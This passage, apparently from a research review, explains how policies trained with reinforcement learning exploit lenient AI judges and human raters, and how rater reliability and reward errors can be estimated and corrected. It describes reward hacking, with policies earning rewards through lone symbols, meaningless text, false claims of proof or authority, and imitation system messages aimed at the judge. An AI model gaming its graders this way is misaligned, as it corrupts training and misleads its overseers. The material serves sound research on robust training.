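With $e$ = 0.1, an answer that should win 90 per cent of the time wins 82 per cent of the time.

Lv and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. They then trained policies with versions that agreed with the human verdicts 65, 75 or 85 per cent of the time. The policy trained with the 85 per cent version beat the one trained with the 75 per cent version by a net margin of only 4 percentage points, and the one trained with the 65 per cent version by 25 points. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers, and three graduate students reached similar conclusions.

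Accuracy may not fully explain that drop, because the least accurate version also gave different answers very similar scores. The experiment also used people's verdicts as the standard, so it measured errors in predicting raters, not errors by the raters.

We can only infer that leniency among human graders would cause the plateaus and collapses that Egashira and colleagues found, because no one has planted a chosen weakness in a group of human raters and trained a policy on their verdicts. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues. In their study, people accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, although the rewards came from a reward model or a program.

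People are also less predictable than a rule that accepts a word every time. Egashira and colleagues tested weaker versions of their rules. When the grader accepted "python" answers 80 per cent of the time, the model learned very slowly, but its accuracy didn't collapse completely. At 50 per cent, the model no longer exploited the word, and training was almost normal. The errors that had caused plateaus also did less damage as they became less consistent.

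If the developer assigns answers to the three raters at random, a trick that fools only Ruth works at most a third of the time, while one that fools all three can work every time. The 50 per cent result comes from one word in an arithmetic task, so it isn't a safety threshold for human raters. But it suggests that a developer should worry more about a moderate weakness that all the raters share than about a severe weakness in one rater, if the policy can't predict which answers that rater will grade.

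## Seven judges with different weaknesses: predicting which one a policy exploits

Egashira and colleagues planted one fault at a time in a perfect grader, so they knew what the policy might exploit. A real judge has many weaknesses, and testing the judge on its own doesn't show which of them a policy will exploit.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran into this problem when they fine-tuned a small judge of mathematics answers to make it more accurate. The fine-tuned judge recognised more correct answers than the original, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 rounds of training against it, a policy learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. In tests, the original judge also accepted lone symbols 24 per cent of the time and meaningless text 21 per cent, but the policy trained against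 it never exploited either weakness.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such cases by exposure. A policy earns a reward for a bad answer only if it writes that answer and the judge then accepts it, so both rates matter:

$$\text{exposure} = p \times a$$

Here $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that are of a given bad type before training, and $a$ is the judge's false-positive rate for that type. Multiplying the exposure by the number of answers per update, 256 in the paper's runs, gives the expected number of rewards for that type per update.

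Suppose a judge accepts one type of bad answer 90 per cent of the time, but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 answers. That type earns about 0.02 rewards per update. If the judge accepts another type only 30 per cent of the time, but the policy writes it 4 times in 100 answers, that type earns about 3 rewards per update. The second type should take over first, although it would rank as the lesser problem in a test of the judge.

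To measure exposure, a developer needs a sample of the policy's answers and the judge's verdicts on known bad answers, but not the perfect grader that conditional advantage requires.

### Planting bad answers

Lyu and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems with whole-number answers. The judge was given the correct answer and decided whether the model's answer matched it. The judge's verdict was the only reward.

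None of the 14 types of bad answer in the study contains any real mathematics. Some are stray symbols or meaningless text. Others assert that the answer is correct or imitate instructions to the judge, and one is only the opening words of a solution.

The seven judges had very different weaknesses. xVerify accepted each type of exploit on at most 0.4 per cent of 471 test problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone symbol on 85 per cent of them but almost never accepted any other type.

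The untrained policy hardly ever wrote such answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of its own correct work, after replacing some of them with bad answers. Each type of bad answer made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples. They built three starting policies this way and rotated the percentages, so that every type had each percentage once. This changed how often the policy wrote a type of answer without changing how often a given judge accepted it.

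They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 updates each:

- 24 runs combined four judges, three starting policies, and either hard or easy questions.
- 9 runs tested the other three judges on hard questions.
- 3 runs used a policy with no planted answers.

Every ten updates, the policy answered 100 test questions twice. The researchers counted a type as exploited once wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row.

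### Which weakness came first

The policy exploited a weakness in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the type it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy wrote that type. That type had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs, and was the type the policy wrote most often in only 2. In 5 runs it led on neither measure.

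Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Each exploited type had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by that point, and doubling a type's exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began. No type that started below 1.92 expected rewards per update was exploited in the main runs.

The false-positive rate was still informative. Given one exploited and one unexploited type from the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97 per cent of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 94 per cent. Exposure was much better at predicting which of a judge's several weaknesses the policy would exploit. The design favoured exposure in this comparison because the highest dose was 13 times the lowest, which guaranteed large differences in how often the policy wrote each type.

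Six later runs were a harder test. The researchers planted only two types in each run, making up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions. The table gives the first run for each pair.

| Pair | Planted type | Share of policy's answers (%) | Judge accepts (%) | Expected rewards per update | Exploited first |
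|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.1 | 61 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | Claim of proof, with no proof | 0.6 | 90 | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | Lone symbol | 2.5 | 69 | 4.3 | Yes |
| 2 | Opening words only | 0.7 | 86 | 1.5 | No |
| 3 | Claim of proof, with no proof | 1.4 | 90 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 3 | Imitation system message | 1.9 | 30 | 1.4 | No |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the type with the higher exposure. Predictions based only on the false-positive rate would have been wrong for the first two pairs, and predictions based only on the policy's habits would have been wrong for the third.

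Another experiment suggests that a policy can also fail to exploit a weakness because it seldom writes the answer that would reveal it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a policy a bonus for one irrelevant habit at a time, such as praising its own answer. In two of eight settings, the policy never learned to collect the bonus, and the researchers suspect that the habit was too rare in those settings. On one dataset, the policy took 116 updates to start exploiting a bonus for certain words and 478 to start exploiting one for self-praise. The words appeared slightly more often in good answers, while self-praise appeared more often in bad answers.

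### The more accurate judge

Lyu and colleagues included both the original and the fine-tuned judge from the experiment by Huang and colleagues. On the policy's ordinary answers, half of them right and half wrong, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9 per cent accurate and the original was 93.3 per cent accurate. On hard questions, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

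The same three starting policies were trained against both judges, so only the judges differed. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original judge, and the opening words of a solution on 61 per cent, compared with 37 per cent. The original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92 expected rewards per update with only one of the starting policies, and only that policy exploited it.

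An accuracy test on ordinary answers would miss this weakness because almost none of those answers are lone symbols. The same could happen with human raters, since a developer who screens them on typical answers learns little about how they judge a rare type that training might later make common.

### Why exploitation needed hard questions

Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, which the untrained policy had answered correctly once or twice in eight attempts. It had answered the easy ones correctly five to seven times. The judges accepted bad answers of the 14 types equally often on hard and easy questions, so they were no more lenient on the hard ones.

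The difference comes from comparing each answer with its group. In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The 7 and 8 appear because the training software uses the standard formula for estimating a standard deviation from a sample. If the judge accepts only one answer, $q$ is 1/8 and the advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, $q$ is 3/4 and the advantage is 0.54. A bad answer is therefore reinforced more than four times as strongly when it is the only one accepted as when five others are accepted too. In the runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard questions and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so each accepted bad answer was reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly on hard questions.

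Rejected answers matter too. An accepted answer scores $1-q$ above its group's average and a rejected one scores $q$ below it. If the judge accepts a type of answer with probability $a$, its average score relative to the group is

$$a(1-q) - (1-a)q = a - q$$

Training therefore reinforces a type of answer only when the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's answers on average. Suppose a judge accepts a lone symbol 60 per cent of the time. On hard questions, where the judge accepts only 20 per cent of all answers, the symbol becomes more common. On easy questions, where it accepts 65 per cent, the symbol falls slightly below the average and becomes less common, even though the judge still accepts it 60 per cent of the time.

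For the dose rule, leniency would then be most dangerous on questions where few of the policy's answers pass. The experiment doesn't fully isolate difficulty, because the hard and easy questions also came from different mixes of sources.

### Later takeovers and patches

The condition for reinforcement also explains why a policy may exploit one weakness first and later switch to another. In one run with the second pair in the table, the policy began to exploit the lone symbol after 40 updates. As symbols filled each group, the average acceptance rate moved towards 69 per cent. The judge accepted the opening words 86 per cent of the time, which was still above that average, so they began to spread ten updates later and had replaced the symbol by the end of training. The same thing happened in two of the other five two-type runs. In another, the type that the judge accepted more often had already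 disappeared from the policy's answers, so it couldn't take over.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one type outright, as a developer might after discovering a weakness. The policy exploited another type in all four. When the rule blocked the type that the policy had originally exploited first, exploitation began only 10 or 20 updates later. Exposure predicted the first type exploited in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth, the judge accepted the type that exposure had predicted 30 per cent of the time but accepted 26 per cent of all answers, so that type had almost no advantage and didn't spread.

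### Would this happen without planting?

Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 types. At that rate, the policy would have earned about 8 rewards for such answers over 300 updates, even if a judge had accepted all of them. That is far fewer than the hundreds of rewards that preceded exploitation. The policy exploited nothing in the three runs without planted answers.

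The experiment therefore shows which weakness a policy finds first when several are available, but not how often that situation arises naturally. It can arise naturally, since the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment learned to submit symbols and meaningless text without any planting. That policy was a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, and was trained for longer. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small policy on one kind of mathematics, and a larger model might find types of bad answer that nobody thought to list.

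### A pool of judges or raters

Each run had a single judge, whereas many human raters usually judge a chatbot. We can infer from the formulas what would happen with a mixed pool of judges, but Lyu and colleagues did not test it.

If the developer assigns answers at random and hides who will judge them, the policy faces the pool's average acceptance rate for each type of answer. If rater $j$ judges a share $w_j$ of the answers and accepts the type with probability $a_j$, that average is

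$$\bar{a} = \sum_j w_j a_j$$

and the type's exposure is $p \times \bar{a}$. The table applies this to two ways of breaking the dose rule, with each rater judging a third of the answers.

| Unsourced dose that | Ines accepts (%) | Tomas accepts (%) | Ruth accepts (%) | Pool accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calls itself "the standard dose" | 0 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| ends with "check with your pharmacist" | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

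If the policy writes both types equally often, it should exploit the pharmacist line first, even though Ruth accepts the other type more than twice as often as any judge accepts the line.

Mixing raters doesn't make Ruth's leniency harmless. On hard questions where the pool accepts 20 per cent of all answers, a type of answer it accepts 30 per cent of the time still gains. If only raters like Ruth accept a type, the pool's acceptance rate for it is 0.9 times the share of answers they judge. That rate exceeds 20 per cent once their share passes about 22 per cent, so the type would gain if one rater in four were like Ruth, but not if one in five were.

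Automated judges provide some related evidence. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the plain average of two judges' scores. It scored 0.307 on a medical test, between the policies trained with each judge alone, which scored 0.296 and 0.338. In an experiment in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that even a majority vote of five judges kept a shared blind spot.

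The closest test of random assignment randomized the criteria instead of the judges. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria, and ignored a random part of the list at each update. The judge applied the same criteria to all the answers to a question, so their scores remained comparable. A developer using several raters could likewise have the same rater score all the answers to a question.

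Yang and colleagues calculate that dropping criteria at random leaves the average direction of training unchanged before the scores are divided by their standard deviation. In practice, it reduced exploitation but didn't stop it. With an 8-billion-parameter model and science questions, a stronger judge's score for the policy fell 21.5 points from its peak when the training judge used every criterion, and 16.4 points when about half were dropped each time. Yang and colleagues' intuition, which they haven't established, is that the extra randomness may discourage a policy from relying on any one criterion.

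### When false positives did little harm

In another experiment, a policy collected rewards for wrong answers throughout training and ended up no worse as a result. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used a public set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. These tests accept some wrong programs. A later project wrote about a hundred more tests per task. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward and an otherwise identical group with the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main question and analysis before collecting the data.

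After 400 updates, the original tests had given 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the extra tests. On tasks that neither group had trained on, the group trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points more accurate. The data ruled out a loss much above 0.75 points from training with the original tests, and both groups had improved. About half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests, such as rejecting correct code.

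When a wrong program and a correct one both pass, they receive the same advantage, so training favours neither. This helps explain why the policy didn't learn to write more wrong programs. In about 12 per cent of the groups with at least one passing program, however, every program that passed was a false positive, so the reward did favour wrong code. The share of false positives still didn't grow, nor did it grow in 800-update runs with two other models, although one of those tests could have missed a modest rise. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes.

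The mistakes were also too varied for a policy to learn one and reuse it. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong differed from one another. A wrong program that passes three particular tests is useless on the next task, whereas a lone symbol can earn a reward on thousands of questions.

Yue and Vance found the same distinction in 814 training runs that taught models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Each judge accepted some wrong answers, and the policy trained with that judge memorised those answers. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

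Errors about a whole kind of question did spread. In training, one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. On new questions of this kind, the policy then refused to answer 98 per cent of those it could answer correctly before training. In a separate test with a more lenient grader, Yue and Vance changed only those 12 verdicts, from all accepted to all rejected, and the refusal rate rose from 5 to 90 per cent. An audit of a random tenth of the 750 training questions would probably have included one or two of the 12.

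If raters' errors work the same way, a rater who wrongly passes a single answer about ibuprofen does little damage beyond that question, but one who wrongly fails a dozen good answers about children's medicines could teach the policy to stop answering questions about them.

Zhang's result covers small models, short tasks and fairly short training. It doesn't show that weak tests are safe for a model that can recognise them and write code to pass them.

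### Does a stronger judge help?

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether exploitation depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, using 12 combinations of policy and judge on school mathematics problems. The judges did not receive the correct answer, unlike those in Lyu and colleagues' study, so they had to work out for themselves whether a solution was right.

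The table shows how often seven of the judges accepted wrong answers from the smaller policy, which had half a billion parameters. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 per cent of correct answers at the start.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted, updates 101–150 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27 | 86 |
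| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28 | 76 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43 | 99 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27 | 89 |

Within each family, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Across families, size predicted acceptance poorly: the three largest judges accepted between 47 and 89 per cent of wrong answers.

Wang compared two combinations of judge and policy, chosen in advance, to test whether a judge's resistance to exploitation depends on its own ability or on its advantage over the policy. The first judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as its policy, and the second had 4.9 times as many. If the relative advantage determined how long a judge resisted, the first should have lasted at least as long as the second. Instead, its false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting level to 100 per cent after about 26 updates,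 compared with 90 updates for the second judge, which was stronger in absolute terms. Another pair of combinations gave the same result, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

None of the 12 combinations improved the policy's accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points on average. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with correct rewards, so we can't attribute its lack of progress to the judges.

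A difference in the bad answers probably explains why these results differ from the case where the policy exploited the more accurate judge more often. Wang's policies wrote fluent solutions with a wrong method or an arithmetic slip, and a judge that is better at checking ordinary solutions accepts fewer of those, but the answers that Lyu and colleagues planted contained no solution to check.

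## Estimating each rater's reliability and severity

A developer could allow for Ruth's leniency if it knew how often she passes bad answers. Measuring that directly would require the correct verdict on everything she judged, which would make her own verdicts unnecessary. Medicine has a similar problem when observers record different things about one patient and nobody knows who is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers.

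### The Dawid-Skene method

The method has four steps:

1. Guess which answers are good, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each rater passes good answers and bad ones. These two rates make up the rater's error table.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the chance that each answer is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. An answer with a 42 per cent chance of being good now counts as 0.42 of a good answer and 0.58 of a bad one.

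Suppose Ines, Tomas and Ruth all judge the same 200 answers.

| Ines | Tomas | Ruth | Number of answers | Majority verdict | Chance of being good after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 86 | Good | 100% |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 10 | Good | 100% |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 4 | Good | 42% |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | 50 | Bad | 1% |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | 10 | Bad | 0% |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | 40 | Bad | 0% |

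The majority vote splits the answers into 100 good ones and 100 bad ones. By that standard, Ines passes 96 per cent of the good answers and none of the bad. Tomas passes 90 per cent of the good and 10 per cent of the bad, and Ruth passes all of the good and half of the bad.

Step 3 multiplies the starting odds that an answer is good by one ratio for each rater:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \prod_{j} \frac{P(\text{rater } j\text{'s verdict} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{rater } j\text{'s verdict} \mid \text{bad})}$$

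For the four answers that only Ines failed, the starting odds are even, so

$$\text{odds} = 1 \times \frac{0.04}{1.00} \times \frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{1.00}{0.50} = 0.72$$

which is a 42 per cent chance of being good. Ruth's pass only doubles the odds, because she also passes half of the bad answers. Ines's fail divides them by 25, because she rarely fails a good one. The majority accepts these four answers, and the method narrowly rejects them. Two more rounds lower the chance to 23 and then 13 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. By then the estimates treat Ines as someone who makes no mistakes.

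Ruth fails so few answers that a fail from her is strong evidence against the answer. Throwing out her verdicts would waste that evidence. Using the error table keeps it while giving her passes less weight.

A later model, presented in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), estimates how difficult each item is as well as how skilled each labeller is, so a mistake on a hard item lowers a labeller's estimated skill less than a mistake on an easy one. The model labelled images more accurately than a majority vote, on both simulated and real data, and was robust to labellers who gave wrong answers on purpose.

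### When the estimates go wrong

The multiplication in step 3 assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose Ruth starts to share Tomas's view that "the leaflet says" counts as a source, and the number of answers they both pass but Ines fails rises from 4 to 44, with all other counts unchanged. Once the estimates settle, those 44 answers each have a 74 per cent chance of being good, and Ines appears to reject 27 per cent of good answers. Ines was the only one applying the rule, but her estimate gets worse because the method counts Ruth and Tomas's shared mistake as two independent judgements.

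If all three raters pass every answer that ends with "check with your pharmacist", the method has no disagreement to learn from and accepts all of those answers.

Estimating reliability also requires enough items that several raters have judged. With only two raters, you can't tell from a disagreement which one is wrong. If Ruth has judged only four bad answers and passed two, her true pass rate for bad answers could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent.

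The model also assumes that each answer has one true label, which is reasonable for the dose rule. But when raters choose the more helpful of two answers, a low reliability estimate may only mean that a rater has unusual tastes.

### Severity on a common scale

An error table treats all bad answers alike, but a lenient rater is more likely to pass a near miss than a terrible answer. Severity models allow for this by placing raters and answers on one scale. The best known is the many-facet Rasch model, which examiners use to adjust for strict and lenient markers. It gives the odds that rater $j$ awards answer $a$ a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$:

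$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = q_a - s_j - t_k$$

Here $q_a$ is the answer's quality, $s_j$ is the rater's severity, and $t_k$ is how hard it is to reach score $k$. Further terms can account for other influences, such as the question's difficulty. For a pass or fail score, with $t$ set to zero, the chance of a pass is $1/(1+e^{-(q_a-s_j)})$.

Suppose Ines has a severity of 1 and Ruth has a severity of −1. They judge answer X, of quality 1, and answer Y, of quality 0.

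| Rater | Chance of passing X | Chance of passing Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50% | 27% |
| Ruth | 88% | 73% |

Each rater is more likely to pass X, the better answer, than Y. But if Ines judges X and Ruth judges Y, X has a 50 per cent chance of passing and Y has a 73 per cent chance.

Severity drops out when one rater compares the two answers, because it lowers both by the same amount:

$$(q_X - s_j) - (q_Y - s_j) = q_X - q_Y$$

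In the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 1 gives both Ines and Ruth a 73 per cent chance of choosing X. This is a strong argument for training on comparisons.

The same cancellation occurs in group relative policy optimisation if one rater scores every answer to a question, because subtracting the group's mean removes a constant shift. The shift doesn't cancel if different raters score answers in the same group. Suppose four answers are equally good, Ines gives three of them a 3, and Ruth, who is a point more generous, gives the fourth a 4. The fourth answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the policy learns to prefer the fourth answer only because Ruth scored it.

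Differences in raters' criteria don't cancel out even when a rater compares two answers. If Y contains "the leaflet says" and Tomas values that phrase at 1.5 points, the gap he sees is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and he chooses the worse answer 62 per cent of the time. To capture this, a model needs a separate term for Tomas's preference for that phrase and enough of his verdicts to estimate it.

Severity estimates also depend on overlap between raters. Suppose Ruth is the only rater who judges answers about sports supplements, and she judges nothing else. Raising her severity by 1 and the quality of every supplement answer by 1 leaves each $q_a - s_j$ unchanged, so no amount of such data can show whether Ruth is lenient or the answers are good. To tell the difference, other raters would have to judge some of the same answers, or Ruth would have to judge some of theirs.

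### Using reliability in training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to preference training. They used helpfulness judgments from MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and from 11,824 comparisons in HelpSteer2.

For each pair of answers, a rater chooses A, B or a tie, so each rater's error table has three rows and three columns. The rater's reliability is the average of their accuracy on A's, B's and ties. A rater who correctly identifies 80 per cent of the A's, 40 per cent of the ties and 78 per cent of the B's has a reliability of 0.66, close to MultiPref's average of 0.646. Ties have a lot of influence on this measure, so a rater who always picks the better answer when there is one but never declares a tie scores only 0.67.

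Reliability then enters training in two ways. First, the method picks the most probable label for each pair and discards the pair if that label is a tie. Second, it gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. It ignores tie votes at this stage, weights the remaining votes by reliability, and calculates the share $P$ that favours each answer. The agreement score $s$ is

$$s = 1 + P_A\log_2 P_A + P_B\log_2 P_B$$

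which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The training loss for that pair is then multiplied by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\right)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement.

Suppose Ines and Tomas, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, prefer A, and Ruth, with a reliability of 0.5, prefers B. Then A gets 75 per cent of the weighted vote, $s$ is 0.19, and the pair's weight is 0.59 when $\lambda = 1$. The weight would be 0.88 if the raters were unanimous and 0.50 if the weighted vote were evenly split. The adjustment is gentle, since an even split still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous verdict.

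The researchers trained two small chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The baseline gave every rater an equal vote. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, an automatically judged test, after correcting for answer length.

| Data and training method | Llama 3 8B, equal votes (%) | Llama 3 8B, with reliability (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, equal votes (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, with reliability (%) |
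|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 | 63.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 | 42.9 | 54.6 | 55.8 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 | 31.8 | 44.3 | 46.4 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 | 40.3 | 31.0 | 38.5 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 | 38.8 | 47.6 | 48.2 |

All twelve results improved, eight of them by a statistically significant amount. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, ten of the twelve improved. Most of the gains were small, and some of the largest came where training on equal votes had made the model worse. Qwen won 49.1 per cent of its AlpacaEval comparisons before any of this training, and every version trained on HelpSteer2 did worse, with or without reliability estimates.

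Most of the benefit seems to come from the new labels. When Llama was trained with DPO on MultiPref, the new labels alone raised the win rate from 35.6 to 37.5 per cent, while weighting alone raised it to only 35.8. The new labels also removed many doubtful pairs by turning them into ties, which rose from 12 to 29 per cent of MultiPref and from 12 to 32 per cent of HelpSteer2. To check whether removing weak data would be enough, Huang and colleagues dropped the pairs on which MultiPref's raters had said they were least confident, but the win rate reached only 36.1 per cent. A tougher check would drop the pairs with the most evenly split votes, removing as many pairs as their method did.

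A more basic weakness is that HelpSteer2 contains no rater identifiers. The researchers used each verdict's position in the list as a stand-in, as though the first verdict on every pair came from one person, the second from another, and so on up to six. Three positions had higher average scores than the rest, which looks like lower severity, and the estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. But each position may contain verdicts from many people, and the differences could come from how the dataset orders its verdicts. The improved win rates suggest that the positions carry some useful information, but a developer can't use them to identify which rater needs retraining.

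### Fixing the scale with two reference points

Instead of estimating each rater's reliability, the mean-and-variance reward models of Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer an average score and a spread. Fang and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't determine these numbers.

In these models, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their averages divided by their combined spread. Adding the same amount to both averages leaves the gap unchanged. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number doesn't change the chance either, because the number cancels in the division. Averages of 2 and 1 with spreads of 1 therefore fit the data exactly as well as averages of 4 and 2 with spreads of 2.

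Neither change alters which answer ranks higher, even under cautious scoring. But the scale matters once a policy trains on the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the drift penalty $\beta$. In practice, the learned averages and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information about disagreement beyond what the average provided.

The solution is to ask a different kind of question about single answers. Choose two fixed thresholds, $\tau_1$ for "acceptable" and $\tau_2$ for "good", and find the probability that an answer's score exceeds each one. Convert the probabilities to positions on the standard bell curve, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Two equations then determine the answer's spread $\sigma$ and its average $\mu$:

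$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of verdicts call an answer at least acceptable and 50 per cent call it good, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, which gives a spread of 1 and an average of 1. If the figures for another answer are 69 and 50 per cent, its average is also 1 but its spread is 2. Direct comparisons between the two answers would split evenly and would not reveal the difference in spread.

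For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on MultiPref, adding reference labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on the RewardBench test set from 73.2 to 80.4 per cent. On a second test set, PPE-P, accuracy rose only from 57.7 to 58.2 per cent, below the 59.3 per cent scored by an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Across the experiments, using half of the reference labels gave nearly the same accuracy as using all of them.

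Those labels came from automated judges and an existing reward model, not from people, and the thresholds were cut-off points in their scores. The result therefore shows that coarse labels help, but not whether human labels would work as well. Human raters would have to agree on what "acceptable" means. Ruth would call more answers acceptable than Ines would, so the reference points would bring back the differences in severity that comparisons had removed.

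### Correcting for known error rates

When an automatic grader marks single answers right or wrong, a developer can measure its error rates and adjust the scores. Take a false-positive rate of $f$ and a false-negative rate of $m$, with $J = 1-f-m$ as before. Replacing each observed score $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{J}$$

makes the average score correct. If $f = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Good answers pass 80 per cent of the time and average exactly 1, while bad ones pass 10 per cent of the time and average exactly 0.

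Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this a backward correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their alternative, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, $m$, and reweights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average. This can work without knowing $f$. Suppose each accepted answer gets a weight of $m$ and each rejected one a weight of $-(1-m)$. With $m = 0.2$, good answers average $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. Bad answers average a negative weight whatever $f$ is, as long as $J$ is above zero.

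To estimate $m$ during training, the researchers had a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10 per cent of them was enough. When the grader rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gain over a plain rule was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

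*Noise-corrected GRPO* uses known answers to estimate how often a reward model accepts wrong solutions and how often it rejects correct ones. The researchers set aside a fifth of a mathematics dataset, altered the numbers in half of the correct solutions, and recorded how often a reward model accepted each kind. One reward model accepted 2 per cent of the altered solutions but rejected 39 per cent of the correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent, the largest gain in the tests with real reward models. On programming problems, the reward model accepted 53 per cent of the bad programs, which left little usable signal to recover, and accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points for one model and 0.1 for another.

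The usual scaling of advantages, which subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, would cancel the correction completely, because $\hat r$ is only a shifted and stretched copy of $\tilde r$. The researchers therefore either left out the division or divided by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

Without the division, and with the same error rates for every question, the correction divides each advantage by $J$. In the objective, this is equivalent to multiplying the drift penalty $\beta$ by $J$, so tuning $\beta$ might provide some of the same gain. Dividing by $J$ can strengthen a weak signal but can't reverse one that points the wrong way.

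That limit matters when errors follow a pattern. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the reference answers to half of a set of mathematics questions with the model's most common wrong answers. The grader therefore always rejected the right answer to those questions and accepted the wrong one. The forward correction gave no consistent improvement, even though the researchers supplied the true error rate. That method and four other modified training methods all scored 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points below ordinary training on clean data.

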